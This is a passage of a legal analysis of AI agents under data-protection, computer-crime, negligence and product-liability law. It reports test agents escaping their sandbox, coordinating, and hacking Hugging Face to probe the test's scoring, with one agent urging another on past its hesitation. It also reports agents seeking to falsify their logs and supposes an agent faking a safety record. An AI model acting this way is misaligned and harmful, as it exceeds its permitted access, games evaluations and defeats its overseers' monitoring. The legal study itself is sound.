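Article 22 would still protect the applicant if a reviewer merely clicked to approve the company's rejection. If the reviewer really reconsidered the file, the rejection would fall outside Article 22, and the applicant would reasonably lose the right to contest it under that article. The applicant would keep other GDPR rights, including the right to see their data and have errors corrected.

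At many letting companies, an employee will spend two minutes reading the agent's summary and score, and will agree with nearly all of its rejections. If a separate company produced the score, it would probably count as that company's automated decision under *SCHUFA*. If the letting company's own agent produced it, the answer is less clear. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection when one company produces a score and another uses it, and that gap doesn't exist here because the letting company holds all the information. But it would be odd if applicants had more protection because the letting company bought the score from someone else.

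How often the reviewer disagrees with the agent is weak evidence of how well they review, since a good agent would rarely need correcting. The company could instead add some deliberately wrong rejections to the queue and see whether the reviewer catches them. It should also check how long each review takes and whether the reviewer can see the original documents. The AEPD adds that software can hide details that might bias the reviewer, such as an applicant's name, which many clerks now see.

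### Explaining an agent's decision

The GDPR entitles people subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check indicated that she might not pay. The court held that she had a right to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand.

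The court suggested that the company might satisfy this right by telling the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

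An agent's log of 30 steps is the kind of detailed account the court thought inadequate. The agent could write a short, clear explanation instead, but that explanation might not be true, and the applicant is entitled to the principles the company actually applied. Testing a change in the data is more promising. The company could rerun the application with a monthly income of £2,500 instead of £2,000 and see whether the agent still rejects it.

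Unlike a fixed scoring formula, an agent may give different answers to the same application. The AEPD explains that a small difference, such as a delay in an outside service, can change the steps the agent takes. To test whether income mattered, the company would have to run the application many times at each income, using copies of the same sources. It might find that the agent rejects the applicant in 70 out of 100 runs at the lower income and 20 out of 100 at the higher one. The applicant would learn that both income and chance mattered, and the company might find the role of chance hard to justify.

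Article 22 therefore fits agents reasonably well on who must give reasons and when, but giving true reasons is harder. The letting company could do this by having the agent only collect documents and answer questions, and using a simple published formula for the scoring.

### Reforms in Britain, California and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since changed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general prohibition on automating significant decisions from February 2026. A company may now automate such a decision if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The old restrictions mostly still apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

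In Britain the letting company would no longer have to argue that automation was necessary, as long as it offered these safeguards. The Act also makes the point about clicking explicit, since a decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can make regulations about what this phrase covers, so they can respond to new kinds of agents without a new Act, but they could also narrow the protection with less parliamentary debate.

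The ICO's January 2026 report on agents gives only limited help with the details. The ICO describes it as early thoughts and sets out four possible scenarios for the next two to five years. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO expressly does not present the report as guidance. The lawyers Gillham and Luo (2026) identify its main concerns as transparency, human oversight, data minimisation and "purpose creep", the gradual use of data beyond their original purpose. The ICO promised to monitor developments through 2026 and work with developers and deployers so that they know what the law requires. According to the law firm Howes Percival, the ICO also planned to consult on new guidance about automated decisions.

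California's rules are more specific about human review. In September 2025, the state's privacy agency completed regulations for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, including those about housing, must comply by 1 January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The employee who pressed "approve all" would fail this test, so there would be no need to argue about what "solely" means.

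Californians will be entitled to notice before a business uses such technology on them and to information about how it worked in their case. They will often be entitled to opt out too, but a business need not offer this if people can appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. The rules cover only businesses within the state's privacy statute, generally those with annual revenue above about $26 million or a large trade in personal data. A landlord with 40 flats would probably be exempt, although its tenants need homes as much as a larger landlord's do. The Californian rules cover fewer organisations than Article 22, but are easier to apply to those they cover.

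The European Commission wanted to make Article 22 more permissive as well. Its Digital Omnibus proposal would have reworded the article as a list of conditions under which companies may automate significant decisions. It would also have changed the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract, so that a company could rely on it even if a human could have made the decision.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that an early Council compromise had dropped the change to Article 22. A draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to the automated decisions that article covers. But one of its recitals kept the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a human could take. The recital added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.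 Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the shift of much of the GDPR reform into recitals and regulators' guidance, which can influence how courts read a law but do not bind them as its articles do.

The governments also disagreed about how neutral the GDPR should remain. The Commission had proposed an exception that would let companies developing and operating AI process some sensitive data they had not meant to collect. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology could undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. The May draft kept the exception but said it should not cover sensitive data collected through prompts while people use an AI system. If the letting agent gave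 its model an applicant's email that mentioned an illness, the company would therefore be very unlikely to qualify for the exception.

The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until a text agreed by both institutions takes effect. If the wording about necessity survives, the letting company could argue that automated screening is necessary for its contracts even though an employee could read the applications. It would still have to offer a human review to anyone who contested a rejection.

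## Computer crime law and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

European regulators can fine a company for misusing personal data without proving that its managers knew what its software was doing. Under American computer crime law, by contrast, a prosecutor must usually prove that somebody meant to enter a computer without permission. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to, and lawyers still disagree about whether anyone committed a crime.

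### The breach

The breach targeted Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

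OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into software supplied for the test and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and METR found that many agents had impossible tasks. On 8 July, some of these agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

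The agents also reached the internet, and by 11 July they were attacking Hugging Face. About 700 of them took part, and they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

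METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. The agents had already worked out the hidden codes, but expected the scoring system to reject any code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI says that "no human directed" these actions. However, the agents' written reasoning contains passages that would look like guilty knowledge if a person had written them. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another reasoned that it should not do real harm and paused, but within six minutes a third told it to go ahead.

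OpenAI's staff chose to run the test with fewer safeguards than the company's products have, and OpenAI's technical report concludes that the product safeguards would have detected the incident. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

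The news led Anthropic to review its own tests, which showed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left test environments online, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions. By late September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Outside researchers had also found that OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May. Meta and Google also made disclosures. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) called such incidents "seemingly routine".

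### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main American hacking statute. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet and is largely technology-neutral about how an intruder gets in. Its main offences combine an element about entering the computer with one about what happens next.

| Offence | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
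| Obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | The intruder obtains information |
| Computer fraud | Knowing access without authorisation, with intent to defraud | The intruder gains something of value |
| Sending harmful code | No access needed, but the sender must knowingly transmit the code | Intentional damage |
| Reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage caused recklessly |
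| Damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage and loss, even if accidental |

Access is not hard to prove. The Act applies to people and organisations, so an agent cannot be a defendant, but a person can access a computer through a program. OpenAI's systems sent the commands, so a court could treat the entry as OpenAI's, at least in the physical sense.

Authorisation is an even simpler question. Anyone may visit Hugging Face's public pages, but the company had not given OpenAI or its agents permission to access its internal servers.

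The results in the right-hand column could also be established. The agents obtained private data, which is enough for the first offence. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Merely copying a file may not qualify, but running unauthorised code on dozens of servers might.

The obstacle to the case against OpenAI is intent. In 1986 Congress raised the standard for the first offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to protect people who accessed someone else's files by accident. Johnson reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until the attack was over.

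Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills a bystander can be guilty of murder. That rule would not help a prosecutor here, because OpenAI meant its agents to attack only the software supplied for the test. Attacking that software was lawful, so there was no criminal intent to transfer.

The law on corporate crime doesn't supply the missing intent either. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of work, at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an employee, and no employee had the necessary intent.

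Victims can sue under the CFAA for damages or a court order. They usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which the cost of investigating a large intrusion would easily exceed. But they can sue only over a violation of the Act, so the civil claim depends on the same mental element as the crime. They also cannot sue under the Act for negligent software design. Hugging Face's chief executive said his company would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

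### Whether companies are already exposed

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a company in OpenAI's position may already be liable under the reckless damage offence. On their theory, a company recklessly disregards a known risk if it switches off safeguards on a model built to find security flaws and leaves it with some connection to the outside world. OpenAI both developed and used its agents, so it made all of these choices itself.

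The provision they quote applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage. The access itself must be intentional, not merely reckless, so their theory works only if a court treats the decision to run a risky test as intentional access to Hugging Face's computers.

They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet. The program copied itself much faster than Morris had expected, and the court held that the prosecution did not have to prove he meant to cause damage. But Morris had designed the program to enter other people's computers. The case is therefore good authority against a company that sends an agent to break in, even if the company did not expect the damage, but weak authority against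 one that did not expect its agent to break in at all.

Their other example, *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), has the same limitation. The court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that allegedly damaged a car, but Porsche had sent the update intentionally.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these incidents under the current statute. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) likewise sees hacking law as assuming that a human intended the break-in.

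Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's analysis, distinguishes cases by what the user asked for. If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If the instructions are vague, a court may have to consider how foreseeable the break-in was. If neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected it, intent is very hard to prove.

Alston & Bird suggests that wilful blindness could matter in the middle group. American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that stopped its staff from reading agents' logs for fear of what they would find might meet this test. From the published accounts, OpenAI's failure to follow up on what one team saw in May looks more like poor communication than wilful blindness.

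Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance, because after several incidents companies know what their agents can do. This argument is reasonable for recklessness and will get stronger with each disclosure. It is less convincing for intent, because a company can know that some of its agents may break into something without knowing about any particular break-in.

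An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI but creates no new offence. The Attorney General, Todd Blanche, has promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. But the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes (ABC News, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026), which would exclude OpenAI.

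State law may be more promising. On 29 September the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it broke the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's statute covers anyone who accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed, which suits agents better than the federal wording, but it still requires the defendant to act knowingly.

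### Ohm's testimony

The day after that lawsuit, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who had argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws in 2010, testified. He invited senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

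Ohm described a gap in the law and did not claim that OpenAI was guilty. He told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases. He thought consumer protection law and ordinary claims for damages might help, and praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable". But he told Liu that relying on existing law would produce a lot of confusing case law, and that clearer legislation would be better.

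He recommended two changes in particular. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Congress could amend the CFAA to let people sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack, and could impose strict liability for serious injury or death. Liu's version of the second proposal also covers damage to critical infrastructure.

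The CFAA already allows civil claims, so the first proposal would change little unless it also removed the need to prove that a human intended the access. If it did, Hugging Face could recover its costs without anyone having to decide whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Relaxing the mental element is sensible for compensation claims, where the only question is who should pay for the clean-up.

### When the user agrees and the website objects

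Nobody had given OpenAI's agents permission to enter Hugging Face. In most disputes over agents, a customer will have let the agent use their account, but the website will want to keep it out.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that logged in to customers' accounts with passwords they had supplied and shopped for them. Amazon alleged that the visits continued after it told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the browser. A federal court granted a preliminary injunction because it thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims. It reasoned that the access could be unauthorised even though the customers had agreed to it. When Alston & Bird described the case on 30 July 2026, the injunction was on hold and an appeal was pending before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

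The ruling follows *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a case about ordinary software. Facebook users had let another company use their accounts to gather their contacts and messages in one place. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had sent the company a letter telling it to stay away. The court compared this to a bank barring someone who has a customer's permission to open the customer's safe deposit box.

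Alston & Bird takes *Amazon v. Perplexity* as a sign that courts can apply existing law to agents, because it did not matter whether a human directed each visit. That is right about authorisation, but the case does not show how courts would treat a break-in that nobody intended, since Perplexity had built Comet to log in to websites like Amazon's and knew that Amazon objected.

Perplexity's best argument is that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. A shopper may ask a relative to place an order, and Amazon would rarely know or care. The ruling also gives large websites considerable power, since they could bar independent agents while offering their own. But the website owns the servers and has to deal with any fraud or mistaken orders. Legislators could settle this conflict better through consumer or competition law than judges can through a hacking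 statute, which only lets them decide whether the agent may access the site.

The letting company faces a milder version of the problem, because its agent logs in to a listings site whose terms forbid automated visitors. In the Ninth Circuit, breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. But if the site blocked the account or told the company in writing to stop, later visits would probably be unauthorised.

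If that letter arrived in the inbox that only the agent reads, a court hearing a civil claim might well hold that the company had been informed, because the letter went to its usual address. In a criminal case, though, the manager could truthfully say that nobody at the company knew about the ban.

### Possible repairs

Ohm's substitution could become a legal test. A court would ask whether a person who did what the agent did, with the same information, would have committed an offence. If so, the company would be liable for the agent's act as it would be for an employee's. Representative Ted Lieu makes a similar comparison in support of a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, writing that a human who did the same would have committed a felony (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*). This approach is technology-neutral because it applies the same standard to people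 and agents, and a company would gain no legal advantage by replacing an employee with an agent.

The attack on Hugging Face would probably fail the test, but some of Anthropic's incidents might pass. A person told that an exercise was offline might honestly mistake a real company's server for part of it.

Proving what an agent "knew" would be harder than Ohm's example suggests. METR found that agents had looked for ways to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it assessed contained small alterations. If courts used an agent's reasoning as evidence of its developer's guilt, developers would also have a motive to train models not to write incriminating sentences, which would make the models harder to monitor. A court could avoid some of these problems by relying on the instructions and data the agent received, as in the adaptation of Mance's test suggested earlier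 for contracts.

Another approach is to place legal duties on the agent itself. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that agents have legal duties without the rights of a legal person, and that developers design them to refuse to break the law. The duties could come from existing technology-neutral laws, but this approach still depends on capability, because a duty makes sense only for a system that can work out what the law requires and act on it.

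An agent cannot pay a fine, and imprisonment would not punish it. In practice, legal duties on agents would still give developers a standard for training and testing, and give courts a breach for which a person or company could be liable. The Hugging Face attack shows that a duty alone is not enough, because some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

Congress could instead adopt one rule for attributing the acts of automated systems across all crimes. Fraud, like hacking, requires intent, so a prosecutor would face the same difficulty if the letting agent invented a rival applicant to push up a rent. A general rule would cover both offences and would be technology-neutral.

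Australia's federal Criminal Code offers a partial model. It treats a company as having intended an offence that it expressly or tacitly permitted, and prosecutors can prove permission by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. A prosecutor might call this tolerance, but OpenAI could answer that it discovered the pattern only after the breach. Even a general rule would therefore leave hard cases, and it would be a blunt way to handle offences as different as fraud and homicide.

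Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have chosen a narrower repair, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced it, though LaCasse described it a day later as still planned. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, sets out its main terms:

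- An operator, roughly the user in this report's terms, would be criminally and civilly liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.
- The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

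The bill covers only AI agents, and its rule for developers depends on whether the agent can hack. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could, since it was measuring their hacking. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and its own finding that its product safeguards would have caught the attack would count against it. The words "should have known" also prevent a developer from benefiting by not testing for the ability.

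The same words raise a fairness problem. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the bill as making AI firms liable for "reckless design", and recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. A developer who didn't know about a risk but should have has been careless, not reckless. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and carelessness is a weak basis for imprisonment. Congress could keep the lower standard for compensation and require recklessness for a crime.

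Bailey doubted that amending the CFAA for these incidents would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be technology-neutral. Congress could meet that objection by making it an offence to recklessly cause unauthorised access by any means. This would cover agents, viruses and later technologies, but it could also catch a security researcher whose scanner strayed onto the wrong network, or a small business that misconfigured its web crawler. Security experts have long complained that the CFAA is too broad, and Congress required intent in 1986 to protect people who enter a system by mistake. Congress could protect most of those people by limiting the new offence to operators who know their systems can break into computers.

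## Negligence and product liability when an agent causes harm

Ohm suggested to senators that ordinary claims for damages might help where hacking law falls short. The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on such claims to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). In September, Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

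Existing law is less generous to victims than this. They usually have to prove that somebody was careless, and product liability, the main exception, covers only some kinds of loss. Bessent's words, taken literally, describe strict liability, which would be a new rule for most AI. Eastland found few precedents on how careful AI companies must be, or on whether the developer or the user should pay.

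Lawsuits also depend on victims finding out what happened. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a false tip during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Negligence law imposes no general duty to disclose an accident, so the administration was already asking for more than existing liability law requires.

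### Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give the reduction after the journey. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied, but the airline refused.

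In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees, because the airline's chatbot had given him inaccurate information. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, since a business must take reasonable care that what it tells its customers is accurate.

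The case was easy because one company ran the website, answered the question and took the money. Anyone could foresee that a customer might rely on a wrong answer about fares, and the loss was small and easy to calculate. English law would probably reach the same result. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the UKJT's view that a business cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information.

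### Negligence step by step

Cases are harder when an agent injures a stranger. Suppose the letting company also allows its agent to update the building's maintenance records. One flat cannot go on the market because its boiler has an open safety report. The agent marks the boiler as repaired and lets the flat. A month later, carbon monoxide leaks upstairs and injures a neighbour. She has no contract with anyone involved, so she sues in negligence.

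She must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. This is easy to show against the letting company, which manages the building and can obviously injure people by neglecting the boilers, but less certain against the AI developer. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce expects liability to fall more often on careless users and on the makers of narrowly targeted applications. Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for uses they could not foresee. The software firm that built the letting agent is therefore more likely to be liable than the company whose model it uses.

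The neighbour must next prove breach, which means showing that a defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company. The letting company could easily have denied the agent permission to close safety reports. The software firm could have tested whether its agent would close them to reach its goal. To prove breach by the AI developer, the neighbour would have to name a precaution it should have taken in training, which she cannot observe. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, cites this difficulty as a reason for strict liability when the most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm.

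The neighbour's claim would have been simpler if a clerk, rather than an AI agent, had caused the harm through carelessness. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if it chose and supervised them well. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the UKJT rules this out for AI, because a company can be vicariously liable only for somebody who is also legally liable, and an AI is not a legal person. The neighbour must therefore find a careless human decision behind what the agent did.

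That is easy here because the manager gave the agent too much access. But suppose the company had forbidden the agent to touch safety reports, tested it and read its logs every day, and the agent still got around the ban. An employer would normally be liable if a clerk did this, but a company using an agent might not be. A business could therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, without making the boiler any safer.

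The UKJT's final statement narrows this gap a little. Some duties are non-delegable, so whoever owes one remains responsible however the work gets done. The statement's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If the boiler had poisoned the letting company's own caretaker, the company would probably be liable even if it had used the agent carefully.

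The neighbour must then prove causation, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. If the safety report had stayed open, an engineer would probably have repaired the boiler within the month, so the claim against the letting company succeeds. To succeed against the AI developer, she would have to show that a better-trained model would probably have left the report open.

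Experts could test this by running both models in the same situation. Suppose the original closes the report in 30 runs out of 100 and the better one in 5. Better training would then have prevented about 25 of every 30 failures, or 83%, which is more likely than not. If the better model closed it in 20 runs, training would have prevented only a third of the failures, and the claim would probably fail. English courts have sometimes reasoned similarly about diseases, asking whether an exposure more than doubled the risk. In some cases where several breaches combined to cause one injury, they apply a more lenient test, which requires only that each breach materially contributed. The UKJT saw no reason in principle why this test could not apply to AI.

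The last element is damage, and courts compensate personal injury most readily. A court could reduce the neighbour's award if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring her own carbon monoxide alarm.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The letting company could also argue that nobody would have expected software to falsify a safety record to advertise a flat. Developers can make this argument about almost anything an agent does, because agents choose steps that nobody planned.

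The usual reply is that a defendant need only foresee the general kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, a neglected boiler could foreseeably poison a neighbour, and how the company came to neglect it would not matter.

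However, the result depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A splash would have been foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted a minute or two later. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the injured man lost his claim.

The UKJT thinks a developer or deployer is very likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). This test is about foreseeable acts, whereas *Hughes* was about foreseeable harm. A defendant could describe the act narrowly, as falsifying a boiler record, while a claimant could describe it broadly, as taking a harmful shortcut to a goal. The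 broad description is more reasonable because developers already know that agents take such shortcuts and can guard against them without knowing which one will come next.

Under the statement, a developer's exposure to liability thus increases with a system's autonomy but decreases with its generality. The taskforce thinks developers are rarely liable when a criminal misuses their AI, and that the more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. An agent built on a general-purpose model is both autonomous and general, so a court would have to decide early whether somebody misused it or it acted by itself.

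*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about American law, would go further in the victim's favour. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a model's opacity is not inherent. Developers chose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can interpret and predict, so they should not escape liability because of the result. The article covers only personal injuries and makes three proposals:

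- Courts should keep existing rules on foreseeability where these already favour the victim.
- When deciding whether a duty exists, they should use clear categories instead of detailed inquiries into what the developer could foresee.
- They should still examine the facts closely when deciding on breach and on whether the harm was too remote.

The second proposal matters most in practice, because a judge who finds no duty can end the case before the victim sees any evidence. The premise is less convincing, since nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model whose behaviour people can fully predict. But a developer that releases an unpredictable system can still limit what the system can access, and that is reason enough for a duty.

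### Products, defects and manufacturers

Product liability lets a victim recover without proving carelessness, but she must show that what injured her was a product and had a defect. Whether software counts as a product has long been doubtful. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes how American courts have begun to accept that it can. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. The court let her product liability claim proceed because the app could be a product and her claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

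English law is narrower. The UKJT thinks the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will apply to AI mainly where it forms part of a physical product, such as the household appliances mentioned in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. The injured neighbour probably could not claim under the Act for harm caused by a letting agent that exists only as an online service. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing this limit.

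In the EU, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. National laws based on the 1985 directive continue to cover products placed on the market earlier.

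The directive names software and AI to keep an old general rule effective. Its stated aim is the same level of protection "irrespective of the technology involved". It does not cover information as such, so a wrong answer in an e-book falls outside it. It also does not cover a model that volunteers share free of charge outside any business, but a company that builds such a model into a commercial agent can be liable for the model's defects.

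If the accident happened in the EU, two companies might have to compensate the neighbour. The software firm counts as the manufacturer of the agent. The AI developer counts as the manufacturer of a component, the model, and the neighbour could also sue it if the model was defective. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she could sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The letting company gave the agent access to the records, but it is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modified the agent, so she would still have to sue it in negligence.

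A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A notice that the agent can make mistakes would not by itself protect the software firm, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The simplest version of the novelty argument also fails, because under the directive's preamble a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

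If an agent's continuous learning substantially modifies it, the law treats the modified agent as reaching the market at that moment. An agent sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new directive in 2027. Manufacturers have a defence if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This will be difficult to prove where researchers have already published examples of the same type of failure.

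The directive's most useful provisions for victims of AI agents concern evidence. A court can order the software firm to disclose what it knows, in a form that the neighbour can understand, while protecting trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The firm does not disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule, such as a legal requirement to keep logs.
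- The product obviously malfunctions during ordinary use.

If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the neighbour need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. Under the preamble, machine learning can make proof this difficult, and a claimant need not explain how the AI works. The firm can contest each of these points, so the burden of proof is lighter but remains with the neighbour.

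### The missing AI Liability Directive

These rules cover injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused what the AI did.

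The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended that decision in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, saying that national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Socialist and Green members want the proposal revived. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, points out that its fines punish companies but don't compensate victims.

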